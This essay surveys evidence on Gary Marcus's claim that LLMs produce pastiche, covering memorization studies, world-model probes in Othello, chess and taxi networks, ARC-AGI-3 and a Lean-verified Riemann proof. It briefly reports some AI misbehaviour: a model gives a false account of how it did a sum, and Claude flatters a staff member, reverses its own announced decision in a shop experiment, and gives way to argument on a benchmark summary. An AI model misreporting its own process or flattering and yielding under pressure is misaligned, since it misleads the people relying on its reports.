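After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a reader of Alexander's first post gave it all fifteen questions from the post, and it answered every one correctly. The questions had been on the web for some time, so they might have been in its training data, although it also answered a couple of reworded versions correctly. Marcus complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what it trained GPT-4 on, so nobody could explain its successes or predict its failures.

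In *ChatGPT in Shambles*, Marcus describes testing ChatGPT again in February 2025. He asked the free version for a table of US states with population and income, and it left out more than half the states. When he complained, it produced a longer list without Alaska. It then miscounted the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces, at one point treating "h" as a vowel. Marcus saw much the same mix of brilliance and stupidity he had described in December 2022.

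The writer Benjamin Todd replied within days that Marcus had tested an old model. The free version ran GPT-4o, from May 2024. Todd paid $20 a month for o1, a model given extra training in working through problems before answering, and it listed all fifty states with their population densities. For the vowel task, he had run out of patience and asked about US states instead of Canadian provinces, and that worked too. Todd compared this with the earlier rounds, in which GPT-3 could do most of the GPT-2 list after two years and GPT-4 could do most of the next list. Now, he argued, Marcus was criticising limitations that a model already on sale had overcome.

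Marcus had responded to this pattern in 2022, when he wrote that some examples had been fixed but "the general problems have not". Ten days after Todd's post, Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. Todd's evidence doesn't really contradict that, because he credited o1's better answers to its ability to double-check its work, which came from much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The evidence counts more heavily against the idea that systems built on LLMs would keep failing at such tasks.

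The two sides also collected their evidence in opposite ways. Alexander and Todd retested old failures, on which a new model could hardly do worse. Marcus looked for new failures, and a determined person can find some in any system. If the underlying fault is as general as Marcus says, it should be possible to choose a set of questions in advance, keep them out of the training data, and find that each new model fails them.

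## Studies of copying and of what models represent, 2021 to 2026

Lists of right and wrong answers don't show where the answers came from, so some researchers have compared a model's output with its training text or examined the activity inside the network.

### Copied words

In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2021), McCoy and colleagues measured how much of the text generated by GPT-2 and three other networks already occurred in the training data. Because people repeat stock phrases too, they ran the same check on human text that the models had not trained on. The models' text was less novel than the human text in small pieces, such as pairs of words, but at least as novel in whole sentences. The models did occasionally copy long passages, some of more than 1,000 words. GPT-2's new sentences were usually grammatical but fairly often made no sense, for example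 because they contradicted themselves, which is roughly what one would expect from Marcus's description.

GPT-2 dates from 2019. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) gives a more recent figure, for computer code. The open model OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost word for word. Some code is so routine that a model can reproduce it without having memorized it, so the paper compared OLMo with a reference model, which reproduced 1.2%. The functions that only OLMo reproduced made up 0.5% of the set.

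Models can, however, memorize substantial parts of some famous books. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that the share of *The Great Gatsby* that researchers could extract word for word rose from 1.21% to 20.91% across three model sizes, while the models had memorized very little of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*. These figures measure how much text someone can extract by trying, which is much more than a model copies in ordinary use. Developers can also train models to copy less. The Swiss model Apertus was trained with some tokens left out of its training signal, and *Apertus* (2025) reports no verbatim recall even of texts that appeared 128 times in the training data.

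So literal copying is usually a small part of the output. Marcus can accept all of this, because he said the pieces were paraphrased.

### Five skills and a duel

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested recombination directly in *Skill-Mix*. They listed 101 language skills that Wikipedia covers, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. A program picked k skills and one topic at random. The model had to write a sensible passage about the topic that used all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences.

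One question asked for a passage on duelling with a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. In GPT-4's answer, which used four sentences instead of three, a duellist boasts that victory is as certain as "an object's fall to the ground" and would blame any defeat on the uneven battlefield. The researchers tried some four-skill questions themselves and took more than seven minutes on average.

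GPT-4 got full marks on 36% of the five-skill combinations and GPT-3.5 on 4%. When Yu and colleagues removed the most common skills and gave no credit for answers that named a skill they were supposed to show, GPT-4's score fell to 12%.

Had GPT-4 seen these combinations before? Taking a round 100 skills, the number of ways to choose five is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520

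and 100 topics make that about 7.5 billion. It is tempting to stop there and say that no training set could include them all. But Yu and colleagues put the size of an open training corpus, RedPajama, at up to 50 billion sentences, so there would be room. The argument really depends on how rare each combination is. They estimated that, with the commonest skills removed, a given skill has a frequency of at most 0.0144 in the corpus and a given topic at most 0.0022. The expected number of times that five particular skills and a topic occur together is then at most

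0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07

So at most about 7 in 100 combinations had appeared in the corpus, while GPT-4 got full marks on 12 in 100. Even if it succeeded on all 7, its other 5 successes were on new combinations. With six skills, the expected number falls to 0.001 but GPT-4's score falls only to 8%, so nearly all its successes must have been on new combinations.

The estimate assumes that skills occur independently of each other, which the researchers checked only for pairs. It also uses RedPajama in place of GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI keeps secret. But with six skills, the margin is wide enough that a fairly large error would not change the conclusion.

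I think this rules out that GPT-4 was copying or paraphrasing a single passage that already met the requirements, but it doesn't rule out pastiche. Every skill and every topic was somewhere in the training text, and Marcus said that these systems put such pieces together. The result is harder to reconcile with his churro explanation, in which the pieces lose their proper connections when the model swaps them, because a full-marks answer had to make sense and use each skill correctly. But GPT-4 gave such answers in a minority of cases, counting the best of three attempts and with GPT-4 itself as the grader.

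### Which documents an answer depends on

Skill-Mix infers novelty from probabilities, but Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) examined training documents directly in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put 40 factual questions and 40 easy mathematical ones to each of two models from the company Cohere, which had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They then estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced each answer.

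The exact way to measure influence is to remove a document, train the model again and see how the answer changes, which nobody can afford to do 5 million times. They used an approximation:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here L is the model's prediction error on the document, and its gradient ∇L points in the direction that would increase the error. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters the opposite way. H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the error. ∇f shows which changes to the parameters would make the answer more probable, and a document scores high if training on it changed the parameters in that way.

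For factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The influential documents for these questions tended to show a method. A document with the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), in code or ordinary notation, was in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions about the slope of a line with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different.

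The results on factual questions fit Marcus's description quite well, but those on slope questions fit it badly, because applying a formula to new numbers is close to using the kind of rule with variables that he said networks have trouble learning.

But five million documents are only a small sample of the training data. If the models were retrieving worked answers from a few rare documents, the sample would probably have missed them. Ruis and colleagues think such retrieval is unlikely, partly because they found individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions in documents in the sample that had little influence. They had also chosen types of question that the models got right at least 80% of the time, and they don't deny that models sometimes retrieve a memorized solution.

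### Reading a board from a network

Tracing documents doesn't show whether a network keeps track of the situation a text describes. Board games are a good way to test this, because anyone can work out the correct position from the moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. In Othello, players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the discs they trap. The network received only the names of the squares in the order they were played, without the board or the rules, and learned to predict the next move. Its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test for memorization, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with a disc on C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's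 error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. After each move, every layer of the network produces a list of 512 numbers. A probe is a small, separate classifier trained on known positions to predict from such a list whether a particular square is empty, black or white. On positions kept out of its training, the best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong about 26% of the time, so the probe alone could not account for the low error rate.

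But a probe can find information that the network never uses. To check, Li and colleagues changed the network's activity partway through its calculation until the probe's reading of a square switched, for example, from a white disc to a black one. They left the list of moves unchanged. If the network's predictions depended on its internal board, they should now match the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the unaltered network judged against the same altered boards. The method worked just as well on positions that no legal game can reach, where a memorized game could hardly have helped.

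These probes had to be slightly complicated networks themselves, which left some doubt about how directly the network represented the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. When they looked for that instead of black and white, they could read and edit the network's representation of the board with simple linear probes.

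Marcus largely accepted the Othello result. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), he defined world models as "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date) internal representations" of a set of things in some part of the world. He called Othello "the only solid result" he had seen of a generative system reliably maintaining and using such a model. As far as he knew, nobody had achieved this elsewhere, "not in more complicated games".

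Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks on the written records of 16 million chess games between people. Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy in the larger network, compared with 75% in an untrained one. Karvonen then erased a piece that the network was about to move from its internal representation of the board. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%. It also blurred some neighbouring pieces, which may account for some of the 8% of moves that were still illegal.

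Marcus was therefore wrong about more complicated games. But the networks in both studies each learned only one game, while Marcus's chess examples come from general chatbots, for which chess is a tiny part of the training data.

### A taxi driver without a map

Legal moves alone are poor evidence that a model has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four played on a grid 1,000 rows high until the grid is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random has no information about the board, yet all its choices are legal more than 99% of the time because the columns are rarely full.

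Their main experiment used Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained networks on taxi routes, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns ("N", "SW" and so on). They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some variation to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks around the city. The shortest-route network found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

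Then the researchers added detours. At random moments they replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Without detours, 99% of the network's routes were valid. That fell to 66% when they replaced 1% of turns and to 6% when they replaced 10%. About half of the random-walk network's routes were still valid when they replaced 75% of turns. But the map they reconstructed from its routes had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets.

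They also tested commercial LLMs on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two incomplete sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could be true. It scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

For two years this was probably the best evidence on Marcus's side, but it is now more mixed. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the taxi networks and found that the random-walk network has an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's current location from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. They also edited the network's internal representation of the taxi's position, moving it to a different intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections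 they tested, the network then usually chose the turn that led from the new position to the destination.

The network made illegal turns because it packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activity, so their codes overlap. On long trips, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can overwhelm it. Such situations were rare in training. The network then picks a turn that would be legal elsewhere in Manhattan. When Beckmann and colleagues kept boosting the signal for the correct position, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

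The original verdict does hold for the other two networks. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of intersections from the shortest-route network and 17.1% from the one with imitation traffic. So the network with near-perfect routes had hardly any map, while the network whose routes wandered and sometimes went through buildings had a very good one. Marcus often infers from silly mistakes that a model lacks a world model. This result weakens that inference, but it equally weakens the inference that a model with good answers has one.

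Size mattered less than one might expect. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found that adding layers helped a great deal on the taxi task, but widening them hardly helped. When Beckmann and colleagues tested an 88-million-parameter network of the same narrow design, 96.7% of its trips had no illegal turns. The original random-walk network has 1.5 billion parameters.

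In a technical note to the June 2025 essay, Marcus mentions work by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, who argued that LLMs can encode simple facts faithfully but fail to decode them faithfully. The failure in the taxi was similar. Marcus suspected that encoding would also fail for more complicated facts.

### Dallas, a rabbit and a sum

Most of these networks are small, but in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied one of the company's commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons in an LLM usually take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which are active for one recognizable thing, such as Texas. They traced which features influenced which others, then altered features in the real model to see whether the output changed as predicted.

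Researchers asked a language model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The model was not simply repeating a memorized sentence. Its internal features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the answer became Sacramento. A direct link from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the model was reasoning in two steps and using an association at the same time.

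When the swap replaced one state with another, the model produced the new state's capital, so the binding held. That is hard to reconcile with the churro story. The result is still far from the world model that Marcus defined, because the capital of Texas stays the same throughout the sentence and the model had nothing to update.

When Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written a word of the second line. This is surprising because one would expect a next-word predictor to improvise the line and look for a rhyme at the end. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the next line ended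 with the injected word 70% of the time.

The researchers acknowledge that these examples are selective. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. The copy of the model that they built from features is also imperfect, so the most convincing evidence comes from their changes to the real model.

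One of the researchers' smaller findings concerns how the model added 36 and 59. It estimated the total roughly, worked out the last digit separately, and combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. According to the researchers, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately. Marcus's word "pastiche" seems to fit the model's explanation, though the model did calculate the sum.

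## Chess, unfamiliar games and mathematical proofs, 2025 and 2026

Marcus was still using the word "pastiche" in June 2025, by then as a verb. He wrote that ChatGPT forms sentences by "pastisching together bits of language in its training set", and that these bits never become an integrated whole. In the same essay, he defined a world model as a persistent, updatable representation of some set of things. He drew this definition from ordinary software, such as a database that tracks people and their addresses, or Alan Turing's 1949 chess program, which had a board that changed after every move. He accepted that a world model can leave things out, as long as it is trustworthy.

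Marcus also complains that nobody can find where an LLM stores what it knows about a particular person. This test is stricter than the definition, because a network can keep a stable, updatable record spread over hundreds of numbers, as the Othello network does, without containing anything a programmer would call a data structure.

### Openings, middle games and illegal moves

Chess was Marcus's main example. After White's first move there are only 20 possible positions, and thousands of web pages explain how the common openings continue. A model can answer the pawn move e4 with e5 because e5 often follows e4 in text. By the middle game there are billions of possible positions, so past games are little help and the model has to track where the pieces are. He argued that LLMs don't do this, and that this is why they start making illegal moves.

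A reader had sent Marcus a game in which ChatGPT's queen jumped over a knight. When Marcus asked ChatGPT whether a queen can do this, it answered no and explained the rule correctly. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher then got OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to make illegal moves after only four and six moves. Imitation should work best this early in the game, although an opponent's unusual moves can quickly lead to positions outside known opening theory.

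In August 2025 several LLMs played each other in a chess tournament. The Spectator reported that almost all the games began with the Sicilian Defence and that the quality of play was "woeful", which fits Marcus's account. His account is harder to square with the fact that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

ChessBench, a project of the machine-learning engineer Benjamin Brumfield, puts a number on the problem. The figures here come from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of its results that Claude wrote in July 2026. The blogger who requested it, jonathan (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, says that Claude first disputed the claim in the title and gave way after several rounds of argument. So the scores are more useful than the conclusions. The main score is

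coherence = (share of moves that are legal) × (share of games with no illegal move)

The best result was 0.915, for GPT-5.4. Neither share can exceed 1, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. If each side makes 40 moves and each move is legal with the same probability p, the share of clean games is p⁴⁰ and the coherence is p⁴¹. Then p is about 0.998, or one illegal move in about 460, so even a small error rate per move leads to illegal moves in many games. The strongest player, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 0.810, so up to 19% of its games may have included an illegal move.

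The summary relies most on a test of Claude Opus, whose share of legal moves rose from 8% to 73% when it received a list of the legal moves. The model might have lost track of the board, or it might have tracked the pieces correctly but failed to work out which moves the rules allowed. *ChessBench* acknowledges that the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Even with the list, more than a quarter of the moves were illegal, although picking an item from a list requires neither tracking the board nor knowing the rules. Some of the trouble may have been with following instructions. *LLM Chess* (2025) found that many leading models struggled to finish games, even though the instructions were simple and the opponent was weak.

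In one of Acher's examples, o3 tried to capture with a pinned pawn that was shielding its own king from Black's queen. A beginner can make that mistake while looking at the board, so it doesn't necessarily mean that o3 had lost track of the pieces. Moving a queen through a knight looks more like forgetting that the knight is there, but it could also come from failing to check the squares in between.

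*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), a study of networks trained on chess games, calls the share of legal moves a surface-level metric that doesn't reflect whether a network's model of the board is sound. The taxi network trained on shortest routes likewise made almost only legal turns on ordinary trips, though it contained hardly any map of Manhattan.

Newer models make far fewer illegal moves. In a separate, continually updated benchmark, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a model loses the game after two illegal attempts at the same move. On its scale, a program that moves at random is rated 400, and one that imitates human players of roughly club strength is rated 1816.

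| Model | Released | Games | Rating | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | 299 | −500 | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 204 | 6 | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 118 | 1643 | 99.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 27 | 1334 | 99.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | September 2026 | 61 | 1996 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high effort) | November 2026 | 11 | 1867 | 98.2% |
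| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | November 2026 | 13 | 2243 | 99.8% |

The newest models have played so few games that their ratings are rough, and Gemini's could be anywhere from about 2040 to 2450. The two benchmarks agree for some models but not others. o3's 99.2% share of legal moves implies a coherence of about 0.72 by the formula above, and ChessBench measured 0.716. For GPT-5.5, the formula gives less than 0.45, but ChessBench measured 0.890.

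Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct made legal moves 99.6% of the time and played much better than GPT-4, even though it answers without working through the problem first. It was almost two years old when Marcus wrote that LLMs get lost by the middle game. So an LLM of that period could get through a middle game, though the more celebrated GPT-4 couldn't.

Before every move, this benchmark gives the model the current position in two notations, along with the moves so far. A high share of legal moves therefore shows that a model can apply the rules to a position it is given, but it is little evidence that the model could keep track of the board by itself, which Marcus's definition requires.

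It is easier to test whether models can handle positions that nobody has written about. For Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a program played six random moves for each side, continued the game with a chess engine and picked out positions with a single best move, excluding obvious captures. In December 2025 the best model solved just under 40% of the 100 puzzles. Choosing randomly among 30 or so legal moves would solve about 3%, so the model did much better than chance in unfamiliar positions. But it was well behind good players. Five people each tried 20 of the puzzles, and the two best solved 75%.

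### Games without instructions

People have written about chess for centuries, so it is always unclear how much of a model's play is borrowed. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests how well AI systems learn new tasks, tries to avoid this problem by inventing the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous year's results, came close to Marcus's view. It found that the reasoning of leading models was still "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that they reasoned well only about subjects their training had covered.

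The organisation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and people could solve all of them. The test measures whether a player finishes and how many actions it needs.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and named one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", a phrase that fits Marcus's argument well. The model identified what an action did but got the overall game wrong.

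OpenAI blamed the poor scores partly on the harness, the program that passes information between the model and the game. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* (July 2026), the company pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol had already beaten a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended.

GPT-6 Astra then did far better in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. With the second harness and the most reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Once a model had worked out a game's mechanics, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more trial and error than people, even in games they solved.

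Astra wrote notes for itself in a shorthand it invented for each game. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn and the player's position, inventory and direction. In his June 2025 essay, Marcus lists similar information, characters' locations and the main character's inventory, as part of a video game's world model. Another note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for moving parts of a mechanism in order.

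In a third set-up Astra could also run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs for finding routes, combat and moving patrols, and a fourth that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. These programs are explicit models of the game, even by the stricter standard in Marcus's 2025 essay, because anyone can read the rules in the code.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating". He had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, often facing hostility, and now an OpenAI product was building them. He thought the key question was how robust the ability was, which nobody knew, and he expected many problems in open-ended tasks. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the organization doesn't regard the score as proof of AGI.

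Marcus had long argued that reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols, and Astra's use of them in some of its best work supports that view. But in June 2025 he also wrote that everything LLMs do "is through mimicry", and that proper world models don't simply emerge from training. Fifteen months later, an LLM was writing models of games it had never seen. If OpenAI trained Astra in the usual way and added no symbolic machinery, Marcus was right that reasoning requires symbols but wrong about what LLMs can learn. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has published little about how Astra works, as Marcus himself complained.

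The difference between the two harnesses also makes it less clear that Marcus was vindicated. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that Astra saves, while the other also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. With the most reasoning, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% on the other. The readable symbols were therefore not enough on their own to reach the higher score, and some of the information Astra used about each game was in a form that nobody outside OpenAI can read.

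### The Riemann hypothesis

A game takes an hour or two to learn. A better test of the claim that LLM output is recombined human text is a problem that people had failed to solve for more than 150 years. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. As Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it, the number of primes up to n is close to what one would get if each whole number x had a chance of 1/ln x of being prime:

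primes up to n ≈ 1/ln 2 + 1/ln 3 + … + 1/ln n

The hypothesis is that the error never grows much faster than √n. When n is a trillion, for instance, the sum gives about 37.6 billion primes and is wrong by only about 38,000, while √n is a million. The hard part is proving this for every n.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had Claude work with him on how to combine two very different ideas that appeared together in a simplified problem. He then found the right setting in the real problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

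He gives one example for specialists, which starts from an existing proof of a related hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's version of the proof uses functions with repeated zeros at the same point. Finding these zeros involves differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude considered imitating each repetition with a theta lift, an operation that turns one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a million lifts when X is a trillion. Alpöge thought this line alone would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

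Lean, a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, checked the proof, which is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The proof draws on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already written in Lean. The communities that maintain Lean and mathlib verified the result.

Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both in the literature, so in a loose sense Claude was combining things people had written. But nobody had written the proof itself in any wording. The churro explanation also doesn't fit the proof well, because Lean rejects a proof with even one lost binding, and millions of lines without one are very hard to explain as paraphrase.

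But Lean can't show how many bad steps Claude produced along the way. Marcus had raised this in October, when OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), he objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither the failure rate nor whether its model worked back and forth with Lean. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no generality.

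Marcus (2026) made a similar argument about the Riemann proof in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*. He called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought that current AI could not have done it without Alpöge. He compared it to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 and led to little else. The comparison is only partly right. IBM built Deep Blue for chess, whereas Claude is a general model that people also use to write software and answer letters. But Lean and mathlib are specific to mathematics, and doctors and lawyers have no comparable program to certify every step of an argument.

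Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques or concepts. Alpöge describes "simple, new, Fourier-analytic ideas" in the simplified problem and says Claude amazed him tens of times. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so some caution is reasonable, but he is also one of the few people who have followed the argument. In August, Anthropic had described an earlier result by Claude on the same subject more modestly, as extending "the impact and reach of mathematicians' ideas".

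Other mathematicians may need years to judge how original the proof is. It runs to about 250,000 pages, and Aaronson expects them to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct its ideas themselves. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight and be something they can share, and that the AI proofs have not met this standard. That is a serious complaint about what mathematics is for, but it doesn't support Marcus's description much, because an unreadable proof can still contain new ideas.

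### Work that no program can check

Marcus expects AI to do worse where a proof checker like Lean can't verify its work. In the essay on the Riemann proof, he recalled predicting in 2024 that methods relying on checking would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. In June 2025 he had described an open-ended job, running a small shop, that Anthropic gave to Claude. An employee asked whether a 25% staff discount made sense when 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff. Claude called this an excellent point and later announced that it would end the discount codes, but it offered them again within days, and the shop lost money. Anthropic used an older model, so this is weak evidence of how models from late 2026 would do the same job.

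Aaronson points out that checking makes a difference within mathematics too. By 20 November, nobody had needed to retract any AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been wrong.

That supports Marcus's view that size alone doesn't bring reliability. So do the ARC-AGI-3 scores, where the same network did far better with a different program around it. Both improvements came from checking and better memory rather than a larger model, but an LLM was still the main part of each system.

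At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, bet money on whether AI would be able to do ten tasks. On 3 September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. He is not a neutral judge of his own bet, and he wrote this before the mathematical results of October and November.
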